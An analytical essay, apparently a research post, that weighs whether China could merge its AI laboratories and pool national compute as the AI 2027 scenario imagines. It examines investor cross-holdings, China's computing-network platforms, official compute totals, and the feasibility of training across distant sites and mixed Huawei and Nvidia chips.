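DeepSeek completed its second fundraising round in November 2026. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that it raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion), a record for a single round in Chinese AI, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the joint largest investors, each contributing about 10 billion yuan, or 9.57% of the round. Tencent had also invested about 10 billion yuan in the June round and, based on the valuations in both rounds, probably now owns about 4% of DeepSeek.

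Tencent and Alibaba have also both invested in Moonshot and Z.ai. In 2024 Alibaba disclosed that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot, though later funding rounds must have reduced that share. Meituan is a shareholder in DeepSeek but also builds its own models. DeepSeek's other new investors include the state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom and the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator*.

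Cloud companies have good commercial reasons to own stakes in their competitors. A start-up that trains and runs its models on Alibaba's or Tencent's machines is a large customer, and the cloud company's investment will pay off if the start-up succeeds. Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic for similar reasons, and Google still competes with it.

These stakes give the investors little control. Most outside investors, apart from national-level funds, have no vote, and some state investors stayed out because they would not accept this structure. DeepSeek also allowed almost no negotiation over terms and gave investors limited information. Tencent may therefore know little more about DeepSeek's unreleased models than any other competitor does, and it has kept developing Hy4.

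State-owned investors supplied more than a fifth of DeepSeek's second funding round. The round bought about 17% of the company, so their new shares amount to 3% or 4% of it. The state committed more than it did in June, but Liang still decides what DeepSeek does.

Cross-holdings would still make a merger somewhat easier. Tencent might be more willing to accept merging DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai because it owns part of all three, and officials could negotiate with a few large shareholders instead of dozens. But the companies have kept separate laboratories while forming these alliances, so the investments are poor evidence that a merger has begun.

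### What rivals already share

In AI 2027, Chinese companies begin sharing ideas in mid-2026 and are sharing model weights by the end of the year. Real Chinese companies were already sharing some ideas and weights before the story's merger began. When DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai releases a model's weights, rivals can examine its design, adapt it and train on its answers. The developer usually publishes a technical report on its training as well.

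Chinese AI firms use their rivals' published work. Moonshot built Kimi K2, its main model of 2025, on nearly the same design as DeepSeek's V3. Z.ai's GLM-5, from early 2026, uses a DeepSeek method that saves computation by limiting the model's attention to the most relevant parts of a long text. Z.ai had also adopted a training technique that Moonshot had shown to work on large models. Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge that published reports leave out, such as which experiments failed.

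Sharing by publication still differs from the fictional arrangement. Rivals see a model only when its developer has finished it, often months after the important decisions. American companies see it at the same time, so publication does not help China catch up as a private exchange would. Companies can also stop publishing whenever they like. Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed. Beijing's draft export rules could make release less attractive, as could an American ban on Chinese open models, which developers fear, according to Business Standard.

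A formal exchange would also give the companies access to information their rivals keep private, including records of failed attempts. It would probably help weaker laboratories most, because the leader would give away more than it received.

The first stage of the merger in AI 2027 would add less than the scenario implies. The companies already get most of each other's published ideas for free, with a delay of some months. They cannot get each other's chips this way, so a merger would have to be justified mainly by its effect on compute.

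### Who would gain and who would lose

Founders would lose the most control, and Liang is the clearest case. He owned 81.65% of DeepSeek before its second funding round. His remaining 67.4% makes up most of his $55 billion fortune, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). He has rejected investors' demands for influence and would be unlikely to give up control willingly to a ministry or to Alibaba. He might accept a merger that he led, though. In AI 2027, the other companies join one leading firm, and DeepSeek would be a natural choice to be that firm. Liang would then gain chips and researchers, while the founders of Moonshot and Z.ai would go to work for a competitor.

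To merge, shareholders would have to agree on what each company was worth, which would be hard when valuations change so quickly. In June the stock market valued Z.ai at about a trillion Hong Kong dollars (nearly $130 billion), more than double DeepSeek's valuation at the time. In early December Z.ai was worth about HK$185 billion ($24 billion), roughly a quarter of DeepSeek's new valuation. A merger of the two at June's valuations would have given Z.ai's shareholders most of the combined company, a share that would have looked far too large six months later.

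The state could avoid this problem by taking over the research without taking the shares, as it seems to in AI 2027. That would be tolerable for Alibaba's shareholders if the company could still use the resulting models, since its AI laboratory and apps lose billions every quarter. It would be much worse for investors in DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose companies would lose the laboratories they had invested in.

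Foreign investors have more reason than Chinese ones to worry about state intervention. ByteDance has said that global investors own about 60% of it, with the rest split between its founder and its staff. Prosus is Tencent's largest shareholder, and some of Moonshot's early money came from funds that raise dollars abroad. Under pressure from Beijing, Moonshot is closing its Cayman Islands holding company and buying back investors' shares in it so that they can invest directly in the Chinese company. This will leave foreign shareholders with less legal protection outside China if the state later intervenes. Chinese investors, particularly state-owned ones, could expect compensation or a share in the national project.

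A merger would divide staff. Many expect to profit from their shares when their companies list, and a merger before then could make those shares worthless or impossible to sell. With only one large employer, staff could no longer bargain by threatening to leave, and some teams doing the same work at different companies would no longer be needed. But researchers who care most about building AGI might welcome a merger because it would give them far more chips than DeepSeek or Moonshot can offer.

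### Would the weaker firms welcome state pooling?

The smaller companies' chip problem became much worse in November, when Washington restricted the renting of advanced chips abroad. Z.ai and MiniMax each lost about a third of their stock-market value within days, 黃 reports in *智譜從暴漲近20倍到暴跌85%*. An investment strategist quoted there expected Chinese companies to face higher costs and develop models more slowly.

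Z.ai is short of chips it can legally buy or rent, and money would not solve this problem. It raised about $9 billion in the two sales of July and September and lost only about $150 million in the second quarter. At that rate the new money would last more than a decade, although its spending on compute is bound to rise. If officials offered Z.ai, StepFun or MiniMax a guaranteed share of a national pool of chips on condition that they exchange research, their managers would have good reason to consider it.

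HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* reports that even Tencent has warned that its next generation of Hunyuan models may need a longer development cycle because of a reduced supply of advanced computing. Its executives talked about working with partners in other regions and relying more on Chinese chips, but did not ask the state to pool computing resources. They said cloud revenue would not suffer, since WorkBuddy and Tencent's model services can run on Chinese chips.

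The start-ups that would benefit most from pooling have the fewest chips to contribute. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would have to supply most of the hardware, which would help start-ups that compete with their own models. Beijing would therefore need to compel these three companies even if every start-up agreed. It might get further by asking them for a fixed number of chips than by asking them to contribute their laboratories.

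The start-ups' interest in a pool is also a weak argument for a merger. Z.ai needs somewhere to train its next model, and it could rent several thousand good chips from a state-run data centre while keeping its own researchers, methods and stock-market listing. A struggling company might accept a takeover, but it could sell itself to Tencent or Alibaba, which would leave several rivals in place.

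## What China's national computing network pools

China already has a programme that pools compute nationally, but for rent. The government wants its national computing network to link data centres across the country so that customers anywhere can find spare capacity, send jobs to it and pay for what they use. By the end of 2026, officials had made much more progress in recording where China's computers are than in sharing them.

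### From East Data, West Computing to a public utility

According to the chipmaker Intel, the programme began in February 2022 as "East Data, West Computing", a plan to serve eastern customers from western data centres with cheap power. Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy* reports that data centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan ($0.048) per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price around Beijing and Shanghai. The government chose eight hubs and planned ten groups of data centres. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 lists four hubs near many customers (the Beijing area, the Yangtze delta, the cities around Hong Kong, and Chengdu and Chongqing) and four with plenty of green power (Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia). By May 2026 Inner Mongolia had about a seventh of the country's computing power.

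In December 2023 the planning commission and four other authorities issued a plan to turn the hubs into a network, as Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reported. According to a China Daily explainer, the hubs were to receive at least 60% of new compute by the end of 2025. By then, data in demonstration areas was to take no more than 1 millisecond to cross a city, 5 to cross a region and 20 to travel between hubs. Light needs about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres of fibre, so the last target leaves little margin on the longest routes. A 20-millisecond delay is too short for a chatbot user to notice, but it is very long for chips training one model together, which normally exchange data within microseconds.

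In April 2026 a top-level meeting listed computing as national infrastructure alongside water, power and communications, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* (2026). That July, officials and engineers at a conference in Shanghai presented a plan to make computing a public utility, as easy to use as electricity. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports the three stages that Gao Wen described there. Gao directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and wrote the newspaper article that ChinaTalk's Believer cites. In the first stage, engineers enter the country's computing resources in a single live database, which Gao said was about 70% complete. Over the next five years, the network will begin to coordinate jobs among selected participants, at first inside companies or between firms that already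 cooperate. In the last stage, which Gao thinks could take one or two decades, jobs will move among many providers without users knowing where they run.

In AI 2027, the companies need about a year to go from sharing ideas to working as one collective. Gao may be cautious because he is describing a service for the whole public, which is harder to build than a link between a few large sites. But his timetable isn't evidence that the government is using the network to prepare for AGI in 2027.

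### Several networks with one purpose

The "single" network is still several systems under different authorities. The table combines figures from 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), Xinhua's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026), 聯合新聞網's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026), Wu's *Core node of national supercomputing network goes online in Zhengzhou* (2026), and People's Daily Online's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*. An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops.

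| System | Who leads it | What it has connected |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and scheduling trial platform | Planning commission and National Data Administration | 1,450 exaflops monitored (August 2026), 110 exaflops available for scheduling (end of 2025) |
| National computing internet platform | Industry ministry | 362 exaflops (September 2026) |
| China Computing Platform | Industry ministry | 31 provincial platforms, over 2,000 computing products for sale |
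| National supercomputing internet | Science ministry | 3.5 million ordinary processor cores and 250,000 graphics cards (July 2026) |
| China Computing Net | Peng Cheng Laboratory | Computing centres in more than 20 cities |

One data centre can belong to more than one system, so the rows can't be added together. The industry ministry wants the supercomputing internet, the Peng Cheng network and the local platforms to adopt common standards, which would let them exchange computing jobs. It has no evident plan to put them under one operator.

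### How a job reaches a data centre

The industry ministry described the mechanism in its 2025 action plan for connecting computing resources and in a later plan for the network's nodes, which are regional and industry platforms that connect to a national one. A medical software company in Hubei might, for example, want 200 chips for a week to adapt a model to hospital scans.

The data centres that might take the job have already registered with a regional node. Each has a unique code that records the owner, industry, location, type and specification of its machines, and the node files the code with the national platform. By the end of September 2026 the platform had issued 11.98 million codes. Centres must also keep reporting their activity. Xiamen's technical rules for its city platform, for example, require daily figures on equipment and business.

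The software company submits its request to the node's service centre, which searches the listed capacity for suitable chips and a good network route. Scheduling software can then send the job to the chosen data centre. Some platforms work more like marketplaces, where the customer and the provider still have to agree on a deal. By 2025, INESA, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had connected 15 providers with more than 18,000 petaflops to its platform. *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2025) describes this capacity as open to negotiation with companies.

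The scans then travel to the chips over dedicated lines from the state telecom carriers. More than 70 high-capacity links connected the hubs by September 2026. A 400-gigabit line, the kind Hubei has built between Wuhan and other cities, could move a petabyte (a million gigabytes) in about five and a half hours if one customer had it to itself, which is fast enough for a job that takes a week. Peng Cheng Laboratory is also building a direct optical link of about 1,000 kilometres between Shenzhen and Guizhou, with fibre that can carry more than four times as much data, according to HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*.

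The customer pays by the "card-hour" (one chip for one hour) or the machine-hour. The ministry was still testing such sales in 2025 and had not yet agreed on common rules for measuring and pricing compute. In May 2026, Hohhot opened an exchange where customers can buy tokens, the small units of text that models process. 郑 and 牟 (2026), in an article on the National Bureau of Statistics website, write that its trading volume is still unproven. In Hubei, the main users of local computing vouchers are in chip design, healthcare, technology and animation.

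China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom supply the lines and also own data centres, and carriers can resell other owners' capacity. Local governments choose companies to build and run each regional node's marketplace, while the provincial communications regulator controls the registration codes and the monitoring. According to 經濟通's report on the ministry's February 2026 notice, a company building a node needs at least 50 million yuan in registered capital, and most operators need a telecoms licence. Hubei's node opened in November.

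The system gives officials rules, codes and a lot of information, but not ownership of the chips. The plans contain no general power to make chip owners accept computing jobs.

### What the official totals measure

At the November conference where Hubei opened its node, Han Xia, a senior official on an industry ministry technology committee, said that China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September, 146% more than a year earlier. 24 Chasa reports the same total and adds that 52 centres have more than 10,000 AI chips each. The National Data Administration had counted 42 such centres at the end of 2025, according to a Xinhua report on its annual review.

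At about one petaflop per H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, the September total would equal roughly 2.6 million H100s. The official March total of 1,882 exaflops would equal about 1.9 million. ChinaTalk's estimate for April, excluding chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, was about 1.8 million. The March and April figures are close even though ChinaTalk mostly added up chips from manufacturers, importers and smugglers. That makes it less likely that the official total is badly wrong, but there are several reasons not to treat it as a count of H100 equivalents.

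One is precision. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and some chips gain more speed than others from using shorter numbers. The official unit has also changed between reports. The National Data Administration's (国家数据局) review of 2024, *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), gave a total of 280 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic for all kinds of computing. The next year's figure was 1,590 exaflops, but in 16-bit arithmetic and for AI computing alone. The second figure is almost six times the first, but much of that increase could come from the change of unit, because an H100 is about fifteen times faster at 16-bit work than at 32-bit work.

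The totals also add up peak speeds, which chips rarely reach. In 聯合新聞網's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026), Wang Yue of CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, says centres with the same hardware can differ markedly in useful output. She attributes this to how engineers divide a job among the chips, how congested the network is, how quickly the centre recovers from failures, and how well it balances the load.

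Other organisations' figures differ from the official ones. The market research company IDC and the server maker Inspur expected China to reach 2,576 exaflops in 2026, a level the official figure had already passed in September. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】信通院：截至去年6月中國計算設備算力總規模佔全球約兩成* (2026) reports that CAICT's separate count of computing equipment found 782 exaflops of AI compute in mid-2025. The ministry's figure was close, at 788.

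### What officials can see and what they can schedule

By August 2026 the planning commission's trial platform monitored 1,450 exaflops, about two thirds of June's national total. That share is consistent with Gao's 70%. But a centre can report its figures daily without accepting computing jobs from outside users.

The schedulable share is much smaller. The National Data Administration put it at 110,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, about 7% of the national total of 1.59 million. More than 20 scheduling organisations joined the platform the following August, so the share has probably risen. The industry ministry's platform had gathered 362 exaflops by the end of September 2026. If all of that were AI computing, which Han didn't specify, it would be 14% of the total. The supercomputing internet's 250,000 graphics cards would be about a tenth of the total if every one matched an H100, but many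 are probably slower. In AI 2027, by contrast, DeepCent's collective uses almost half of China's compute by mid-2026.

The schedulable share probably excludes most of the clusters that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent use for their own work. The industry ministry's action plan covers only "public" compute. It doesn't define the term, but it aims to connect the public compute of leading companies, which suggests that "public" means the capacity they sell to others. Alibaba, for example, might list some of its cloud services without offering the chips that train Qwen. It also has little reason to list more, since it reports almost no idle cloud chips.

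This leaves out a large part of the best hardware. Internet companies bought 170 billion of the 253 billion yuan of AI servers sold in China in 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's report on a server industry study. Spending is only a rough guide to compute, but if officials can monitor two thirds of the total, they can probably see many of these companies' machines. That visibility could matter more for a merger than the scheduling does. To gather China's chips, Beijing would need to know where they were, who owned them and how busy they were. It would have struggled to find this out in 2022, but it now has much of the information.

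### Many small jobs and one large one

According to CAICT's 2025 study of AI computing centres, training a large general model from scratch takes a high-end cluster of at least 10,000 chips. Centres with hundreds of petaflops, equal to a few hundred H100s, can train or adapt models of up to around ten billion parameters, or run models for users. China has hundreds of centres of roughly this size, many of them the idle ones that local governments built. The network could find them customers, but software for Chinese chips is often so immature that buyers struggle to run their programs well.

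Research is the other main use. ECNS's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) reports that the supercomputing internet serves universities, institutes and small companies that can't afford their own data centres. Peng Cheng Laboratory's network supports tens of thousands of researchers.

All these jobs are independent of one another. If a thousand customers each need a hundred chips, a scheduler can place their jobs in a thousand different buildings. A laboratory that wants 100,000 chips for one training run needs them to work together, and adding up spare capacity in scattered centres doesn't provide that. The comparison with electricity fails here because a smelter can draw identical power from many stations at once, while a training run depends on which chips it gets and how they are connected. The industry ministry wants software that can train models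 of up to ten trillion parameters on clusters of 100,000 mixed chips, but that is a research goal.

Giving one laboratory the whole pool would also displace the network's other users. Customers have paid for their time, and the data centres belong to carriers, cities and companies that expect the income. Beijing would have to cancel the customers' jobs and compel the owners to cooperate, which takes political authority that a booking system doesn't provide.

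If Beijing wanted to favour one laboratory, it would do better to start with a single large site. The supercomputing internet's main node in Zhengzhou has 100,000 Chinese AI chips in one pool built by the state-backed company Sugon. Even if each chip matched an H100, the node would have only 5% of the compute that the fictional zone has in February 2027, but it would still be one of the largest clusters the state could assign. According to HK01, the node is running more than 300 kinds of jobs in 26 fields, including new materials and drug research.

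## Training one model on scattered and mixed chips

Developers prefer to train on chips that are all in one place, like the 100,000 Chinese chips at Zhengzhou. A national laboratory that wanted to train a model on more chips than any single site has would need to use several sites, and probably chips from several makers. Engineers have made progress on both training across sites and mixing chips since 2025, but mostly with models far smaller than the leading ones.

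### Why chips must exchange results

In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different text. The groups repeat three steps, often hundreds of thousands of times:

1. Each group calculates, for every parameter, how a small change would affect the error in its predictions. This list of numbers, the gradient, is as long as the model itself.
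2. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
3. Every group adjusts its copy by the same amount, so the copies stay identical.

If the groups never exchanged gradients, they would end up with several mediocre models, each trained on a fraction of the data.

Exchanging one trillion parameters at two bytes each means moving 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. This takes 160 seconds on a link that carries 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) and 1.6 seconds on one that carries 10 terabits per second. If the calculation for one step takes 20 seconds, the chips wait for 89% of the time on the slower link and 7% on the faster one. Real systems can calculate while they send, but this helps little when sending takes eight times as long as calculating. Distance matters much less than bandwidth, since 2,000 kilometres of fibre adds only about 10 milliseconds.

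A trillion-parameter model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers have to divide the model as well as the text, usually by combining several methods. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (2025), a white paper by Purple Mountain Laboratories, a network research institute in Nanjing, compares the network requirements of each method.

| How engineers divide the work | What each chip or group does | What the network must carry | Can it cross between cities? |
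|---|---|---|---|
| By data | Trains a full copy on different text | Hundreds of Gbit/s for a thousand-chip cluster | Yes, with enough capacity or fewer exchanges |
| By layer | Handles some layers and passes results on | Tens of Gbit/s for each chain of chips | Yes, the easiest to stretch |
| Within a layer | Does part of every calculation | Up to hundreds of gigabytes per layer, with replies in microseconds | No, normally one server |
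| By expert | Holds some of the model's specialised parts | Very high capacity with very little delay | No, one data centre at most |

The last row matters for China because Kimi K3 and many other leading Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their specialised parts, called experts, for each word. Every site would have to hold all the experts for the layers it worked on.

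### Training with fewer exchanges

Low-communication training cuts the traffic by letting each group of chips work alone for many steps. Google DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo, in 2023. All the groups start with the same parameters, θ. Each trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps and arrives at its own version, θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to θ_M for M groups. The method then averages the differences:

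Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

It treats Δ as one large gradient, uses it to update the shared model, and sends the updated model back to every group for the next round. Each update also keeps some of the direction of earlier updates, which gives much better models than simply averaging the copies.

In the trillion-parameter example, 100 steps of calculation take 2,000 seconds and one exchange over the 100 Gbit/s link takes 160 seconds, so the chips are busy 93% of the time, the same as they were on a link a hundred times faster. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the longer they drift, the less useful their average becomes.

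Earlier versions still made every group wait for the slowest at the end of each round. In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) announced a version that removes most of this waiting. Each group keeps training while it sends a small piece of the model at every step, and a coordinating program merges whatever has arrived. Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods could have. Google did not publish the distances between the regions. In its tests on Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for standard training. In a simulation of eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbit/s for standard training.

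The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), compares the two methods at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and finds about the same quality at each size. Its researchers, all at Google, say that Decoupled DiLoCo does better relative to standard training as models grow. That is encouraging for training much larger models this way, but the largest model tested has less than 1% as many parameters as a trillion-parameter model.

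The largest recent training run over ordinary internet links produced a 72-billion-parameter model, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and a blockchain system rewarded useful contributions. Up to 20 participants at a time trained separately for 20 minutes (30 steps), then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 parameter changes, in a very short number format, and added what it had left out to the next round. This made the updates 146 times smaller.

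Lidin and colleagues' link speeds, 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, look too low for this. Their settings imply that each group's compressed update was about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. Speeds in megabytes per second would fit the 70 seconds much better. Even then, each group would have needed about 4 Gbit/s, 1% of the capacity of a single 400-gigabit line between Chinese cities.

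It is hard to tell how much the method reduced the model's quality. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on different data, with nearly twice as much text.

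The run was also small by the standards of leading laboratories. An average of 17 groups took part in each round, or about 135 chips if each group had the minimum of eight. By a standard rough formula, six times the active parameters times the amount of text, the run took about 5 × 10²³ operations. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) uses the same formula to estimate about 10²⁵ for a model by Meituan and 2.4 × 10²⁵ for Kimi K3, about 20 and 50 times as much.

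A merged Chinese project could connect three or four large sites, so it would have fewer copies of the model to reconcile than these volunteers did. The method could also help Beijing hide a project by dividing it among small sites, but a project the size of AI 2027's zone would need at least ten times as many sites as Covenant-72B ever combined.

### China's wide-area test network

China has already built a network that could carry this kind of traffic, the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI), which passed national acceptance in Nanjing on 3 December 2025. It covers 40 cities with more than 55,000 kilometres of optical links and can reserve a fixed amount of capacity for one user, according to Science and Technology Daily's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025).

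The headline result was a transfer of 72 terabytes from China's largest radio telescope. China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) reports that this took 1.6 hours, compared with 699 days over the traditional internet. A time of 1.6 hours implies a speed of about 100 Gbit/s, which is good but unremarkable for a research network. The 699-day figure implies about 10 Mbit/s, slower than many home connections, so the comparison is weak evidence of CENI's performance.

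In another, more informative test in Nanjing, engineers sent data over a reserved channel and an ordinary one, each with 50 Gbit/s of capacity, and then added 50 Gbit/s of competing traffic. The reserved channel kept its full speed, while the ordinary one fell from about 42 Gbit/s to less than 1 Gbit/s. A reserved channel would be valuable in training because one delayed exchange can hold up every chip.

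Liu Yunjie, who leads the project, told the newspaper that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs more than 500,000 training steps, and that each takes about 16 seconds on CENI, or about three months in total. With competing traffic and no reserved channel, each step took at least 20 seconds longer, which would add almost four months.

The newspaper also reports that chips pooled across 2,000 kilometres can reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre with the same compute. It doesn't say how many chips took part, what model they trained or how the engineers measured efficiency. Even if the claim is true for a small test, it may not hold for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

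The white paper, which CENI's builders helped write a few months earlier, makes the claim easier to understand. It proposes keeping exchanges within a layer inside one server and exchanges between copies of the model inside one data centre. Only the results passed from one layer to the next would travel between cities, and these are far smaller than a gradient. If a model represents each word with 8,192 numbers, as Covenant-72B does, a passage of 4,096 words produces 67 megabytes where the model is split, which a 100 Gbit/s link can carry in about 5 milliseconds. A training step may use thousands of passages, but the chips can send the results of one while calculating the next. If sending and calculating overlap almost completely, distance slows training very little, and 98% is plausible.

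The weakness of this method is that traffic grows with the number of chips. A larger cluster runs many chains of chips in parallel, and each chain needs tens of gigabits per second, so a thousand chains would need tens of terabits per second. Both sites must also stay synchronized, so a failure at one stops the other. Low-communication training avoids this problem.

CENI's builders designed their system for companies that adapt an open model such as DeepSeek's with their own data, rather than for developers of frontier models. Adapting a model this way might take a few dozen chips for three days. The Purple Mountain white paper expects developers of the largest models to want all their chips in one hall or, if that proves impossible, at no more than three nearby sites with the same type of chip. It also says that nobody had yet built a system that automatically spreads one training job over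 sites with different owners, chips and locations.

Other Chinese groups are working on parts of the problem. The white paper mentions a training run with mixed chips over 1,500 kilometres, announced by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom, but criticises such announcements for disclosing few details. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* reports a field test by researchers at China Telecom and Huawei. Most of this work comes from state telecoms companies and public institutes, so Beijing could use it without first merging any AI company.

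### Mixing fast and slow chips

Suppose half the chips in a cluster run at 800 trillion operations per second and the other half at 2,000 trillion. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives similar speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910C (752 trillion) and Nvidia's B200 (2,250 trillion). If every chip gets the same amount of work, the fast chips finish early and wait for the slow ones, so every chip effectively runs at 800 trillion. The average speed is 1,400 trillion, so the cluster delivers only 57% of its combined speed. The fast half alone would deliver 71%.

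Giving each fast chip two and a half times as much work would, in principle, let both kinds finish together and the cluster reach its full speed, but this has several drawbacks.

The first is memory. The B200 is three times as fast as the 910C but has only one and a half times as much memory (192 gigabytes to 128). If a model and its working data fill the memory of equal numbers of both chips, the B200s hold 60% of the model, but they would need to hold 75% to balance the work. The 910Cs then take longer to finish their share, and the system reaches about 63% of the chips' combined speed. Engineers can free memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, but the recalculation cancels some of the speed gained.

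Choosing a good split is also difficult. *MemX* (2026) counts about 100 million possible configurations for a 32-layer model on just 16 chips. It also notes that mixing chips from different makers is harder than mixing generations from one maker, because those chips differ in their basic instructions, memory design and connections. Even Huawei's own chips vary, and *ETH* (2026) tests uneven splitting on clusters that combine three versions of the Ascend 910B.

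Chips from different makers also need software to exchange data. According to *HetCCL* (2026), it is hard to write one program that adds up results on every maker's hardware, and existing workarounds are slow. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had some success with smaller models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They reached up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia system by letting the two makers' chips pass data directly to each other, but they did not use Huawei chips.

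A cluster built from weaker chips also needs more of them, so it has more breakdowns. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 has a failure every three and a half minutes, and one of 1.2 million has a failure every 26 seconds. In the Google team's simulations, a single synchronous job on 150,000 chips did useful work 72% of the time if every failure stopped it, and 88% if it could continue without the broken machines. Dividing the same chips into eight groups that trained separately raised the share to 98%.

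Low-communication training can avoid much of the difficulty because each site can use one kind of chip and work at its own pace. The Google team tried this with two generations of its own chips and a model of 2 billion parameters. The slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation. When the coordinating program waited for every group, the chips were busy 84% of the time. When it never waited, the chips were always busy, but average accuracy on image tasks fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Waiting up to one step recovered the accuracy and kept the chips busy.

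These chips came from one maker and differed much less in speed than a 910C and a B200. Huawei and Nvidia chips can also use different number formats. Cunningham notes that DeepSeek trains in an 8-bit format that the 910C doesn't support, though Huawei's newer 950 series does. Groups of chips that round differently might drift apart faster, and nobody has publicly tested this on a large model.

The research partly supports AI 2027's idea that a stolen model could quickly solve the problem of mixed chips. AI agents could plausibly speed up searching millions of configurations, rewriting communication software and testing the results. But better software can't add memory to a chip or increase the bandwidth between two cities. If the companies had installed the chips in the wrong places, moving them into uniform groups would also take much longer than the software work.

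### Training on Huawei's chips

China's other option is to build large uniform clusters from its own chips. Huawei's processors are slower, so it connects more of them tightly. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips so that they can work almost as one machine. Blablová and Rahman found that its connections had less than half the capacity of Nvidia's. They also described Huawei's programming software as buggy and poorly documented, so Huawei has had to send engineers to help large customers adapt their code.

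Of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, more than 90% were trained on Western hardware, according to a July 2025 count. Limits on cluster size have loosened since. *云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践* had already described a single-site cluster of 18,432 domestic accelerators, and companies now claim clusters several times larger.

DeepSeek is the best-known user of Huawei's Ascend chips, but it probably didn't train its latest model, V4, from scratch on them. When it released a preview of V4 in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Ascend, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had done some of the training on Ascend chips. That could mean only the later stages, when developers refine a model that already works.

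According to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder said that its 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. Cunningham thinks this is about right for running models. For training, he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei Ascends, which would make the 16,000 chips equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. He calculates that they could process between 3 and 17 trillion tokens a day, depending on the model, and that DeepSeek's customers use about 3 to 10 trillion. The chips could plausibly serve all of these customers and do much of the later training, but this would leave little capacity for training a large new model.

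Meituan made a more impressive claim in mid-2026, when it announced that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The achievement is smaller than it sounds, because LongCat uses only about 48 billion parameters for each word. Its training therefore took about a thirtieth of the computation that a conventional model of that size would need.

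A rough calculation still supports the claim. Meituan disclosed that its chips had less memory than the 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's H800, so Cunningham infers that they were Huawei's older 910B or something similar. If they achieved 30% of the 910B's rated speed of 376 trillion operations per second, 50,000 chips would need about 20 days without interruption. Cunningham estimates 33 days after allowing for failures and delays. The 30% comes from a Huawei run on about 6,000 chips, and a cluster eight times larger may well have been less efficient.

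Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how often chips failed. It says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. If true, this would show very good engineering, but outsiders can't verify it. LongCat scores near smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on independent tests, well below the leading models.

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer 950DT chips could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days, with a range from 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s would in theory take about five days. China can therefore probably train strong models on its own chips, but slowly and at high cost. Meituan, a food-delivery company, completed its run alone, which is also evidence that a merger isn't necessary. The run is weak evidence about mixed chips, since the cluster seems to have used one type.

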